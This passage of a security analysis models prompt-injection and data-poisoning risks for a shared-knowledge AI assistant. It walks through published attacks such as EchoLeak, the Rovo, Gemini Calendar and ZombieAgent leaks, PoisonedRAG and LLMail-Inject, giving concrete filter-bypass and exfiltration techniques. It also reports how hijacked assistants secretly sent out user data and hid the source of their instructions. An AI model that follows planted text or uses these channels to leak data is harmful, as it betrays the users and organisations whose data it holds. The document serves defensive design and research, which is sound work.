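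Models have become much harder to trick. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If those attempts were independent, a common rule of thumb ($3/n$ for zero successes in $n$ trials) would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the attempts came from 72 scenarios, and attempts within a scenario probably succeed or fail together, so a more cautious bound uses $n = 72$ and is about 4%. Neither bound covers new kinds of attack.

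Even very low success rates matter in a commons. If a planted tip worked once in a thousand retrievals and assistants retrieved it 10,000 times, it would cause about ten leaks. It seems best to record a model's resistance as a reason to rank a path lower, but to keep the path on the list.

### EchoLeak, hop by hop

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the emails and files that an employee can open. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a way to steal that data by sending the employee an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports. The attacker had no account in the organisation and could not query Copilot. The employee only had to use Copilot for normal work. Microsoft had defences at several points along the attack path, but each relied on an assumption that turned out to be false.

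The email was the first step in the attack. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected prompts before they reached the model, assuming they would look like commands to an AI. Aim Labs wrote the instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifier let the email through.

Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. According to Willison, Aim Labs filled it with sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each one. The retriever could then place an outsider's email beside internal documents. Copilot treated anything in an employee's mailbox as fit to help answer any of the employee's questions.

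The third hop was Copilot's answer, where the planted text told Copilot to put sensitive details from its context into the address of a link. Microsoft's filter removed external links from answers, but only those written in the usual style of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It missed Markdown's second link style, which puts the address on a separate line. At this stage the attack still needed the user to click the link, as the Slack AI attack did.

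Aim Labs removed the need for a click by replacing the link with an image. A chat window normally loads images as soon as it displays an answer, so it sends the request, with the stolen data in the image's address, before the user does anything. This disproves the assumption that data leaves only when a person acts.

Copilot's interface also had a content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams preview service was, and that service would fetch any address passed to it. The browser sent a request to the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server. The mistake was to assume that a request to a permitted domain would go no further.

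The email also asked its recipient not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer didn't reveal where the instructions had come from. Reports called the attack "zero-click", which is fair, although the employee still had to ask a question that retrieved the email.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before the public disclosure. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in its assessment of 14 June.

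The GCVE database (2025) lists two severity scores for the vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US standards agency NIST rated it 7.5 (high). Both agree that the attacker needed no privileges and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Only Microsoft also recorded a small loss of integrity and harm that spread beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft's assessment seems more accurate for an assistant that reads other systems' data.

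Reddy and Gujral also estimate which defences would have stopped the leak, though they didn't test them. They expect four to succeed: a list of permitted web addresses, a strict content security policy, a controlled proxy for images, and human approval before Copilot uses external content. The first three act where data leaves the system. They expect that answering only from internal sources by default would not stop the zero-click version. Yet elsewhere they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if emails from unknown senders never inform answers about internal projects. The second statement is right by the definition of a dangerous flow, because Copilot would never combine the email with the internal files. The two statements may differ because users can override a default.

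Willison lists 14 reports of data theft by prompt injection between April 2023 and February 2025, affecting ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and Slack among others. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. EchoLeak came later, so it was not the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, although it has been described that way.

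### An inventory of exits

Closing exits works only if the designers have found them all. Links and images are familiar exits, but they can appear in places nobody thinks of as part of the assistant. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reports that those emails could contain external images, and that opening such an email sent data to whoever owned the image's address. Salesforce's Agentforce had a list of permitted image domains, but one of the domains had expired, and the security researchers who found this registered it themselves. PromptArmor has also reported a leak through images in OpenAI's API logs. For the example assistant, the logs (E5) can therefore be safely struck out only if the page where operators read them doesn't load images.

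Tools that make web requests need their own checks. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack in which planted text led Google's Gemini to send out a user's saved information and location through its browsing tool, which the existing protections against leaks through images and links did not cover. Notion's agent had a search tool that accepted full web addresses as well as search terms, so a "query" could carry a list of clients to an attacker's server.

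Atlassian's Rovo, an assistant that works across Jira tickets and Confluence documents, can leak private data despite a setting that appears to prevent it. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack in which a user uploads a document with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo gathers ticket and document contents, appends them to a URL on the attacker's website and opens it. The attacker then reads the data in the website's logs. Afterwards, the user sees only the suggested ticket updates in the chat.

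The attack worked even when the organisation had turned off web search. That setting removed the search function but left the tool for opening search results, which could still open an address that Rovo had composed itself. An analyst would therefore have been wrong to rule out E2 because web search was off.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and published its findings on 5 August, when Rovo was still vulnerable. In its account of the dispute, The Hacker News (2026) notes that the finding about the web-search setting comes from PromptArmor alone and says it could not confirm a later fix. It also rejects the label "zero-click", since the victim has to upload the file and make a request. However, nobody has to approve the outgoing request.

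A second company, Varonis, reached Rovo's data by another route, which Atlassian closed on 8 July. Varonis made a link that opened Rovo with the attacker's prompt already filled in, and one click by a logged-in user ran the prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Rovo's browsing agent then sent the data out. The hostile text was in S1, the user's prompt, which most analysts would leave off a list of untrusted sources. Neither company reported an attack on a real organisation.

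Data can also leave without a web request. In January 2026 Miggo Security described an attack on Gemini that worked through Google Calendar. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini summarised the day's meetings, including private ones, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the victim a harmless reply. According to The Hacker News, many companies' calendar settings let the attacker read the new event. In SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Miggo notes that the instructions were plausible as a user's own request and became harmful only when combined with the assistant's permissions. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

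Any record that the assistant can write and the attacker can read can carry private data out, even a calendar event, which few people would call "external communication". Researchers have shown similar attacks that put private data into a support ticket the attacker had opened and into a proposed change to a public code repository. The equivalents in the example assistant are E4, if customers can see tickets, and E3, which has the further problem that other tenants read the commons.

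Restricting the assistant to approved destinations helps only if attackers can't collect data there. Anthropic's Claude Cowork limited web traffic to a short list of domains, including Anthropic's API. Willison describes how PromptArmor got Cowork to upload the user's files to that API under an attacker's account, from which the attacker could download them.

An attacker may not even need the assistant to write the data down. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, so that it could open addresses only exactly as it had received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the company's researchers got around this by preparing a separate address for each character. The order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the data. In general, choosing one of $N$ fixed addresses can reveal up to

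$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

With 32 addresses that is 5 bits per request, and a 128-bit secret would take 26 requests.

Claude's web-fetching tool had a similar gap. It could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, as well as links on pages it had fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a site with nested links could get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. A safe outbound channel limits which servers can observe the assistant's choices, as well as what text it can send them.

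OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode, which began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing requests. Willison welcomes it because its restrictions don't depend on an AI system that the attacker could also fool. He also concludes that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

### Delayed flows through memory and stored notes

The search so far treats each session separately. Many assistants, however, keep a memory of earlier sessions, and the example assistant writes notes (E4) that it may later read back (S3). *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, provides a simple notation for this. Let $M_t$ be the memory after session $t$, $x_t$ the user's request and $\tau_t$ the record of the session, including everything the tools returned. Then

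$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

where $\rho$ retrieves the memories $c_t$ at the start of a session and $U$ (here an update operation, not the set of untrusted sources) writes new ones at the end. The attacker adds text to a single tool result in session $t_0$ and does nothing more. The text is now part of $\tau_{t_0}$, the update may save some of it in $M_{t_0}$, and $\rho$ may bring it back in any later session.

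For example, on Monday the assistant reads a vendor's status page (S5) and records what it read in a ticket, without opening any private files. On Thursday a developer asks about a configuration problem, and the retriever returns both the ticket and the file with the API key. Any text that the status page's author planted is now in the same context window as the key, although the assistant hasn't visited the page since Monday. If the designers had ruled out the path from S5 to S2 because web pages and private files were kept in separate sessions, they would have missed this route through the ticket.

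Private data can also sit in storage until the assistant retrieves it together with untrusted text. For example, the assistant might copy the key into a ticket on Monday, then retrieve that ticket on Thursday along with a stranger's tip.

To find these flows, the analyst draws an arrow from E4 back to S3 and another from E3 back to S4, then looks for paths that span several sessions. S3 becomes an untrusted source as well as a private one, which adds another ten candidates. The same six remain as for S2.

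A delayed attack has more chances to fail than an immediate one. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into writing, retrieval and use, all of which must succeed. Memory software often summarises or rewrites what it saves, but the attack can still work if the meaning the attacker needs survives. A search for the exact planted text may therefore miss the stored version.

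But the attacker only has to get the text written once. Suppose the chance of that is 50%, the chance that a later session retrieves it is 20%, and the chance that the model then acts on it is 50%. Over one later session, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. Over 20, if the sessions are independent, the probability is

$$0.5 \times \left(1 - (1 - 0.2 \times 0.5)^{20}\right) \approx 0.44$$

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a low success rate in a single session is a poor measure of the risk from a note that stays in the system for months.

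Earlier research on memory attacks mostly assumed an attacker with more access than *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) does. That paper, which tests data theft across sessions, contrasts its approach with one attack that altered the memory store directly and another that relied on querying the agent. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies planted memories that can later influence how an agent handles files, runs code or uses tools.

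In its ZombieAgent research, Radware was able to plant rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory or working notes, and ChatGPT followed them in later sessions. The attack ran in the provider's cloud, where a customer's own monitoring might not detect it, according to SecurityBrief UK. OpenAI patched the flaws on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

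### Harm without an exit

Some attackers want to influence what an assistant recommends rather than steal data. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one opens an assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which tries to add something to the assistant's memory that will favour the company in later recommendations. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft: ‘Summarize With AI’ Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations* reports more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

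Microsoft counted attempts, so these figures don't measure how often the assistants' recommendations changed. Still, businesses were doing this to real users, whereas the EchoLeak, Gemini and Rovo reports describe researchers' demonstrations. The method doesn't need private data or a way to send data out. It doesn't strictly need the button either. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* notes that hidden text in documents, emails and web pages can also influence an assistant's memory.

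Planted text can also trigger actions. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* describes separate research in which a calendar invitation let the attackers control smart-home devices through Gemini. The ContextCrush demonstration also deleted local files, which was harmful even if no data left the machine.

The trifecta is too narrow to serve as a whole threat model, but Willison presented it as a warning about stolen data, and the same article quotes a broader rule from a paper on design patterns for agents. Under that rule, once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". Meta's Rule of Two, which a later section covers, similarly widens the trifecta's third condition, communication, to include changing things.

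An analyst can add these harms by making a second, shorter list that pairs each untrusted source with each action the assistant can take. For the example assistant, pairing S4 and S5 with E3 and E4 gives four paths through which a stranger could put false entries into the commons or Firm A's own records. The two E4 paths belong on this list even if nobody outside Firm A can read a ticket. A designer can close all four paths by requiring a person to write or check each entry, although the approval study suggests that a quick click on "OK" won't be enough.

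Corrupted answers are harder to deal with, because tips are meant to change what the assistant tells the developer. OpenAI acknowledges the same limit in Lockdown Mode, where a prompt injection can still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. Firm A can have someone check the tips, or it can show developers which tips an answer relied on, but it can't remove the path from S4 to the answer without making the commons useless.

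Wrong answers can also lead to data theft. Willison worries about a software package whose instructions tell programming agents to fetch some test files with a particular tool, when the tool actually steals data. The example assistant can't run commands, but it could repeat such an instruction to a developer who can. If the developer followed it, the tool would send the API key out from the developer's own computer, by a route that isn't on the assistant's diagram.

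## Attacker capabilities: what a contributor can write, know, observe and repeat

Every candidate path for the example assistant starts from text that somebody else wrote, but the list of paths doesn't specify who wrote it or how many attempts they get. A stranger with a website and a maintainer of the commons are very different attackers, although both can plant text.

A capability is something an attacker can do to or through the system, such as posting a tip, changing it after a reviewer has accepted it, or seeing the answer it produced. Capabilities are distinct from motive (why an attacker would bother) and skill (how well they would do it). Designers can only guess at motives, and attackers can easily make up for a lack of skill, since researchers publish the code for their attacks and language models can write new ones. Capabilities mostly follow from how the system works, so a designer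 can list them and sometimes remove them.

### Four adversaries who can all ask questions

Arzanipour and colleagues sort attackers on RAG systems into four types, based on their access to the model and their prior knowledge. A black-box adversary can send queries and see the outputs, while a white-box adversary can inspect some or all of the internals, including the retriever's weights and the document embeddings. A "normal" adversary has no prior knowledge, while an "informed" one already knows part of the training data or the document collection, perhaps from a leak.

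| | No prior knowledge | Knows some of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Queries the system and sees outputs | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
| Inspects the internals | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

The Unaware Observer is the weakest attacker and the Aware Insider is the strongest. Arzanipour and colleagues don't rank the other two, because their relative strength depends on what the attacker wants. The grid suits attacks that work by asking questions, such as membership inference, where the attacker tries to find out whether a particular document is in the knowledge base.

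The same paper gives a formal definition of poisoning. The attacker adds a set of crafted documents $\mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}}$ to the knowledge base, which becomes $\mathcal{D}' = \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}}$. For a trigger query $q^*$, the attack succeeds if

$$\mathcal{R}(q^*, \mathcal{D}') \cap \mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}} \neq \emptyset$$

In words, the retriever returns at least one planted document. In a common variant, the attacker chooses trigger words and tries to get a planted document retrieved for any query that contains one of them. Error codes would make good trigger words in a commons of programming tips, because developers paste them into questions unchanged.

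The grid doesn't fit the definition well. Poisoning requires the attacker to add documents, but the grid has no axis for write access, so an analyst can't tell from the label "Aware Observer" whether an attacker can poison anything. Every black-box adversary in the grid can also query the system, which many contributors of shared content can't do. For example, someone who writes a web page that Firm A's assistant reads has no account at Firm A and never sees the assistant's answers. A write-only contributor is an attacker in this position, who can add shared content but can't query the victim's assistant or see its answers. Such an attacker has less access to the model than the weakest of the four types. The sender of the EchoLeak email was a write-only contributor and could still have stolen a company's files.

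Arzanipour and colleagues also treat an attack as successful at an early point, when the planted document is retrieved. They describe the harm that may follow, such as false or biased answers, but leave it out of the success condition, so a document that the model reads and ignores still counts as a successful attack. The condition doesn't require any private data to be in the context window either, so it can't distinguish an attack that causes a wrong answer from one that steals a key.

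*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) separates attackers who read from attackers who write. Its leakage attacker can query the system but has no control over the database. Its poisoning attacker can write to the database and tries to distort the system's answers. This is closer to what a commons needs, but it omits an attacker who writes content in order to leak private data, as in the Slack AI case.

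The system they propose has this gap. It encrypts each user's private documents, and someone who fails authentication can search only the public ones. When the rightful user asks a question, the system decrypts that user's documents and merges them with the public knowledge base before searching. A planted public document can then reach the context window alongside private ones. Each public entry carries a cryptographic code that reveals later tampering, but a malicious tip that an administrator had accepted would pass this check.

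### What each contributor can do

A fuller list of capabilities starts with where the attacker can write, how many items they can place, whether they can edit an item after approval, and how much they can influence its ranking. For the example assistant, six kinds of attacker are worth considering.

| Attacker | Where they can write | How many items | Edits after approval | Influence over ranking |
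|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous web author | S5 | No limit | At any time, since nobody approves the page | Wording, and anything that lifts a page in web search |
| Commons account holder | S4, by proposal | As many as reviewers accept | Only if edits skip review | Wording |
| One person with many fake accounts | S4, by proposal | More, since limits per account don't hold them back | Only if edits skip review | Wording, plus votes if the commons counts them |
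| Trusted maintainer of the commons | S4, perhaps without review | Many | Yes | Wording, plus any power to feature or remove tips |
| Employee of Firm A | S3, S4, and S2 by sharing files | Many | Yes, in S3 | Wording |
| Firm B, another tenant | S4, by proposal | As many as reviewers accept from its staff | Only if edits skip review | Wording |

If edits skip review, an account holder can propose a harmless tip, wait for a reviewer to accept it and then change the text. A web author has even more freedom, because a web server can send the assistant different text from what it sends a person checking the page.

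The other half of the list covers the attacker's ability to learn. An attacker who can test an attack on a copy of the system, see what happened and try again will usually develop a better attack than one who has to guess. The table below assumes that anyone with an account on the service can use the assistant.

| Attacker | Can rehearse on | Can see | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
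| Anonymous web author | An imitation built with a rented model | Requests that reach their own server | Almost nothing |
| Commons account holder | Their own assistant, which reads the same commons | Requests to their server, and new tips in the commons | A rejected proposal, perhaps a closed account |
| One person with many fake accounts | The same | The same | One account among many |
| Trusted maintainer of the commons | The same | The same, plus the review queue | A position that took time to earn |
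| Employee of Firm A | Firm A's own assistant | Firm A's notes and tickets, and requests to their server | Possibly their job |
| Firm B, another tenant | Its own assistant, which reads the same commons | Requests to its server, and new tips in the commons | Possibly its contract |

The account holder is a write-only contributor to Firm A, but they can test an attack in their own account. They can put a draft tip in their private notes, store a fake API key beside it, and ask the question they expect a developer at Firm A to ask. They can revise the tip until it works before any reviewer sees it. The web author has to guess more, because an imitation of the system may use a different model, retriever or set of instructions.

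Neither attacker learns much when an attack fails in the real system. If the attack works, the stolen data arrives at their server. If nothing arrives, they can't tell whether the retriever didn't return the text, the model ignored it, a filter caught it, or no user asked a question that would trigger the attack.

### Being retrieved and being obeyed

Planted text has to be retrieved before it can do anything, and then the model has to act on it. The chance of success for one query is

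$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

"Obeyed" here means either following a command or believing a false statement. Data theft also requires private data in the same context window and a way to send it out, so this product is an upper limit on the chance of theft.

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024, published at USENIX Security 2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues designed an attack around these two requirements, which they call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then tries to make the assistant give that answer. In their black-box setting, the attacker can't read the knowledge base or query the model or the retriever. This is a stricter meaning of "black-box" than Arzanipour and colleagues use, and it describes a write-only contributor almost exactly.

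The two conditions can conflict. A planted text that merely repeats the question will rank very high, but it gives the model no reason to produce the false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts,

$$P = S \oplus I$$

where $\oplus$ means joining them end to end. $I$ is a short false passage that supports the chosen answer. They had GPT-4 write it and checked that a model reading the passage alone gave the false answer, which took about two attempts on average. $S$ gets the text retrieved. In the black-box setting, $S$ is simply the question, because nothing resembles a question more closely than the question itself.

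The tests used Google's PaLM 2 as the model and covered 100 questions on each of three public collections. Five texts were planted per question, and the retriever was set to return five.

| Collection | Existing texts | Success, black-box | Success, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |

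A larger collection gave little protection. The black-box attack still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time with about 21 million Wikipedia passages in the collection. Only the few texts most similar to the question reach the model, so millions of unrelated texts make no difference.

Knowing the retriever's internals didn't help the attacker much either, so keeping them secret probably offers little protection. In the white-box setting the attacker adjusts $S$ to maximise its similarity score, and on Natural Questions this raised the share of retrieved texts that were planted from 96% to 100%. The success rate stayed the same there and fell slightly on the other two collections. Zou and colleagues suspect that the adjustments damaged the meaning of the text, and that repeating the question also helps to persuade the model.

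Their comparison with simpler attacks on Natural Questions shows how each requirement can fail on its own.

| Planted text | Planted share of retrieved texts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Text optimised only to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
| False passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| A command to give the answer, including the question | 73% | 62% |
| Question plus false passage | 96% | 97% |

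Under the definition by Arzanipour and colleagues, the attack in the top row is a complete success.

The headline success rates depend on a set-up that favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the retriever returned five, so the attacker could fill the entire context with false passages that agreed with one another. Success fell when the retriever returned more texts than the attacker had planted. It was also lower, between 52% and 72%, for an agent that could search several times before answering. The questions had short factual answers, such as who runs a company, which made false answers easy to write and count.

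The attacker also knew the exact question, but the attack didn't depend on users asking it word for word. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions before retrieval, the black-box attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. An attacker targeting a programming assistant can predict many questions from the error messages that popular software prints.

Later research has relaxed both assumptions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and reports better results than existing attacks on several datasets. A one-text attack is more worrying for a commons than a five-text attack, because the attacker needs only one accepted tip and a reviewer has no cluster of similar proposals to notice.

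*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on questions the attacker knows in advance from attacks with wider targets, including questions nobody has asked yet. One of the wider attacks, GASLITE, makes a text rank highly for unseen questions about a concept. Others steer code generation through poisoned examples, documentation or software dependencies, the kind of material a programming commons holds. Of the survey's 64 attack papers, 31 address these wider targets, compared with 2 of its 56 defence papers. The survey also lists 42 papers on poisoning the knowledge base but only 4 defences that mainly protect it at that stage. Experts chose 132 of the 135 studies from 552 eligible ones, so the exact ratios could reflect their choices, but the imbalance is too large to dismiss.

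### LLMail-Inject: a contest for attackers who couldn't see the answer

PoisonedRAG measures whether a model repeats a false statement, but data theft requires the model to take an action. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that tested how often outsiders could cause such an action. Participants emailed a simulated user whose assistant could read the mailbox and send messages. They won if they made the assistant send a specific message to a specific address without triggering a defence.

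The contest had four levels. In the first two, the assistant always read the attacker's email along with others. In the third and fourth, the user asked about a topic and a retriever selected the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker's email had to rank among those ten to be read. In the fourth, the attacker also had to steal data, by making the assistant send a message containing a profit forecast from somebody else's email.

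Participants couldn't see what the model wrote. They knew how the retriever and the defences worked, but not the system prompt or the exact name of the sending tool. After each attempt they learned which stages had succeeded, and there was no penalty for failed attempts.

The main phase produced about 371,000 submissions. The assistant received the attacker's email in about 362,000 cases, and about 3,000 of those passed the defences and sent the right message to the right place. In terms of the formula,

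$$\frac{362{,}000}{371{,}000} \times \frac{3{,}000}{362{,}000} \approx 0.976 \times 0.0083 \approx 0.8\%$$

Here, an attack counts as "obeyed" only if it also escaped detection. The retrieval figure is inflated because the first two levels guaranteed retrieval. Even so, retrieval was clearly not where most attacks failed.

Another 21,400 submissions would have fully succeeded if a detector hadn't flagged them. About 19% of flagged emails caused the assistant to use its sending tool, compared with 4% of the emails that escaped detection. Wording that is more likely to make a model act is apparently also easier to detect.

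Even when less than 1% of submissions succeed, most teams may eventually get through. Against GPT-4o-mini on the theft level, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier, 32% beat a second language model acting as judge, and 17% beat all the defences combined. Averaged over the levels, successful teams needed 89 failed attempts against the classifier and 506 against the judge, but the numbers varied enormously and some teams succeeded far sooner. The difference between a 0.8% success rate per submission and a 60% success rate per team comes almost entirely from persistence, so an analyst who quotes a rate per attempt should also state how many attempts the attacker gets.

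The organisers strengthened the defences in a second phase, and nobody beat the full combination protecting GPT-4o-mini, which is good evidence for using several defences together. But the second phase dropped the two levels with a retriever, and the organisers changed too many things at once to tell which had helped.

The contest's attackers had less information than someone who can chat with the assistant, but more than a write-only contributor. Feedback such as "retrieved, but detected" after each attempt makes hundreds of attempts useful, because without it an attacker may not know what to change. The teams' success rates probably overstate what an anonymous web author could do to Firm A, and are a better guide to what a commons account holder who can rehearse could do.

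### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could get as much feedback as they wanted. The defences were designed to stop jailbreaks and prompt injection, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The group raised most of those rates above 90%.

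Earlier evaluations had mostly replayed a fixed list of known attacks or run a general attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used a loop in which the attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to produce the next batch. The proposals can come from gradient calculations, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model suggests changes, or people. The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants.

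Two of the defences are close to what a designer might try first. Spotlighting marks part of the input with special delimiters so the model can tell trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. One winning text presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, and repeating the user's request does nothing to stop an attack of that kind.

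Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. They tested each defence alone, so their results don't conflict with the success of combined defences in the second phase of LLMail-Inject.

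Even their weakest attacker can query the target and read its output, which the scoring step requires. A write-only contributor can't run the loop against Firm A's assistant, but can run it against a copy and then plant the highest-scoring text. Whether this works depends on how well attacks carry over from one system to another.

Abdelnabi and colleagues have some evidence that attacks carry over quite well. They replayed the contest's attacks on models the participants had never faced and counted how often each model misused its sending tool. GPT-4o did so 58% of the time, GPT-5 mini 47%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort about 23%. A version of Meta's model trained against prompt injection did so 32% of the time, although its rate on older benchmarks was below 5%. The attacks also succeeded 37% of the time against GPT-4o when the researchers turned the email assistant into a simple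 coding agent. The replays left out the contest's detectors, so complete systems should do better.

GPT-5.4 also wrote 500 new attacks based on a catalogue of the contest's successful techniques. With no feedback or revision, 18% worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. A write-only contributor could do the same, and by publishing the attacks on 500 web pages could expect about 10 to work against GPT-5.2.

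### Current models, with one try and with many

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The most useful results give success rates for both single and repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and 63% of the time with 100 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for two later models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on a benchmark of indirect injection.

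| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The tests may differ in difficulty, so the top row isn't strictly comparable with the others, but the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is on the same test. Other companies' models did much worse on that test. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark and 20% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of model therefore changes the risk by a factor of about ten. Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark.

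If attempts were independent, an attacker with success rate $p$ per attempt would succeed at least once in $n$ attempts with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For Opus 5, the formula predicts an attack success rate of about 3% within 15 attempts, and the measured rate is 2%. For Opus 4.5, it predicts 99% within 100 attempts, far above the measured 63%, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail repeatedly in others. The formula is a reasonable cautious estimate when only the single-attempt rate is available, although an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than it predicts.

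Results also vary widely with the model's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, which allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, better safeguards cut the share of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

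The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the true success rate in similar scenarios is probably below about 2.3%. That is an excellent result, but it is weak evidence about an assistant that reads tips and writes tickets, so a designer should still look for a test that resembles the application.

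The type of injection also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. The tests aren't matched, so the gap of about 75 times is only a rough guide. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads a commons.

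All of these indirect tests start with the planted text already in the model's context, so they estimate $P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{retrieved})$ but not the chance of retrieval. Suppose a tip has a 30% chance of being retrieved for a given question, and the model obeys it 0.2% of the time once it is retrieved. The attack then has a 0.06% chance of succeeding for that question. An account holder who can rehearse the attack could raise both probabilities before submitting anything, and someone with fake accounts could submit fifty versions.

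The scores also measure only whether the model follows a command it should have ignored. The false passages that Zou and colleagues used in PoisonedRAG contain no command. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at noticing when retrieved text contradicts what they know. But a tip about an obscure error may be the only information the model has about that error. If the tip recommends the wrong package, a model with a perfect injection score could still pass the recommendation on.

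## Leakage between tenants and into the shared pool

Private data can also reach the wrong people without any injected commands, so a model that resisted every injection could still leak it. The retriever might return Firm A's notes to Firm B, an answer might reveal that a confidential document exists, or the assistant might include a company secret in a tip it proposes for the shared pool.

### Keeping tenants apart

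A service with many tenants can build a separate index (the searchable store of embeddings) for each tenant, or put all tenants' documents in a shared index and enforce permissions with a filter. The filter can limit which documents the search considers, or remove forbidden ones from the results afterwards.

| Design | What has to work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate index per tenant | Every request goes to the right index | Many indexes to run, with a copy of any shared document in each |
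| Shared index, filtered before or during search | Every query carries the right filter, and the database applies it | A database that supports filtered search |
| Shared index, filtered after search | The filter runs before anything else uses the results | Relevant documents may never reach the filter |

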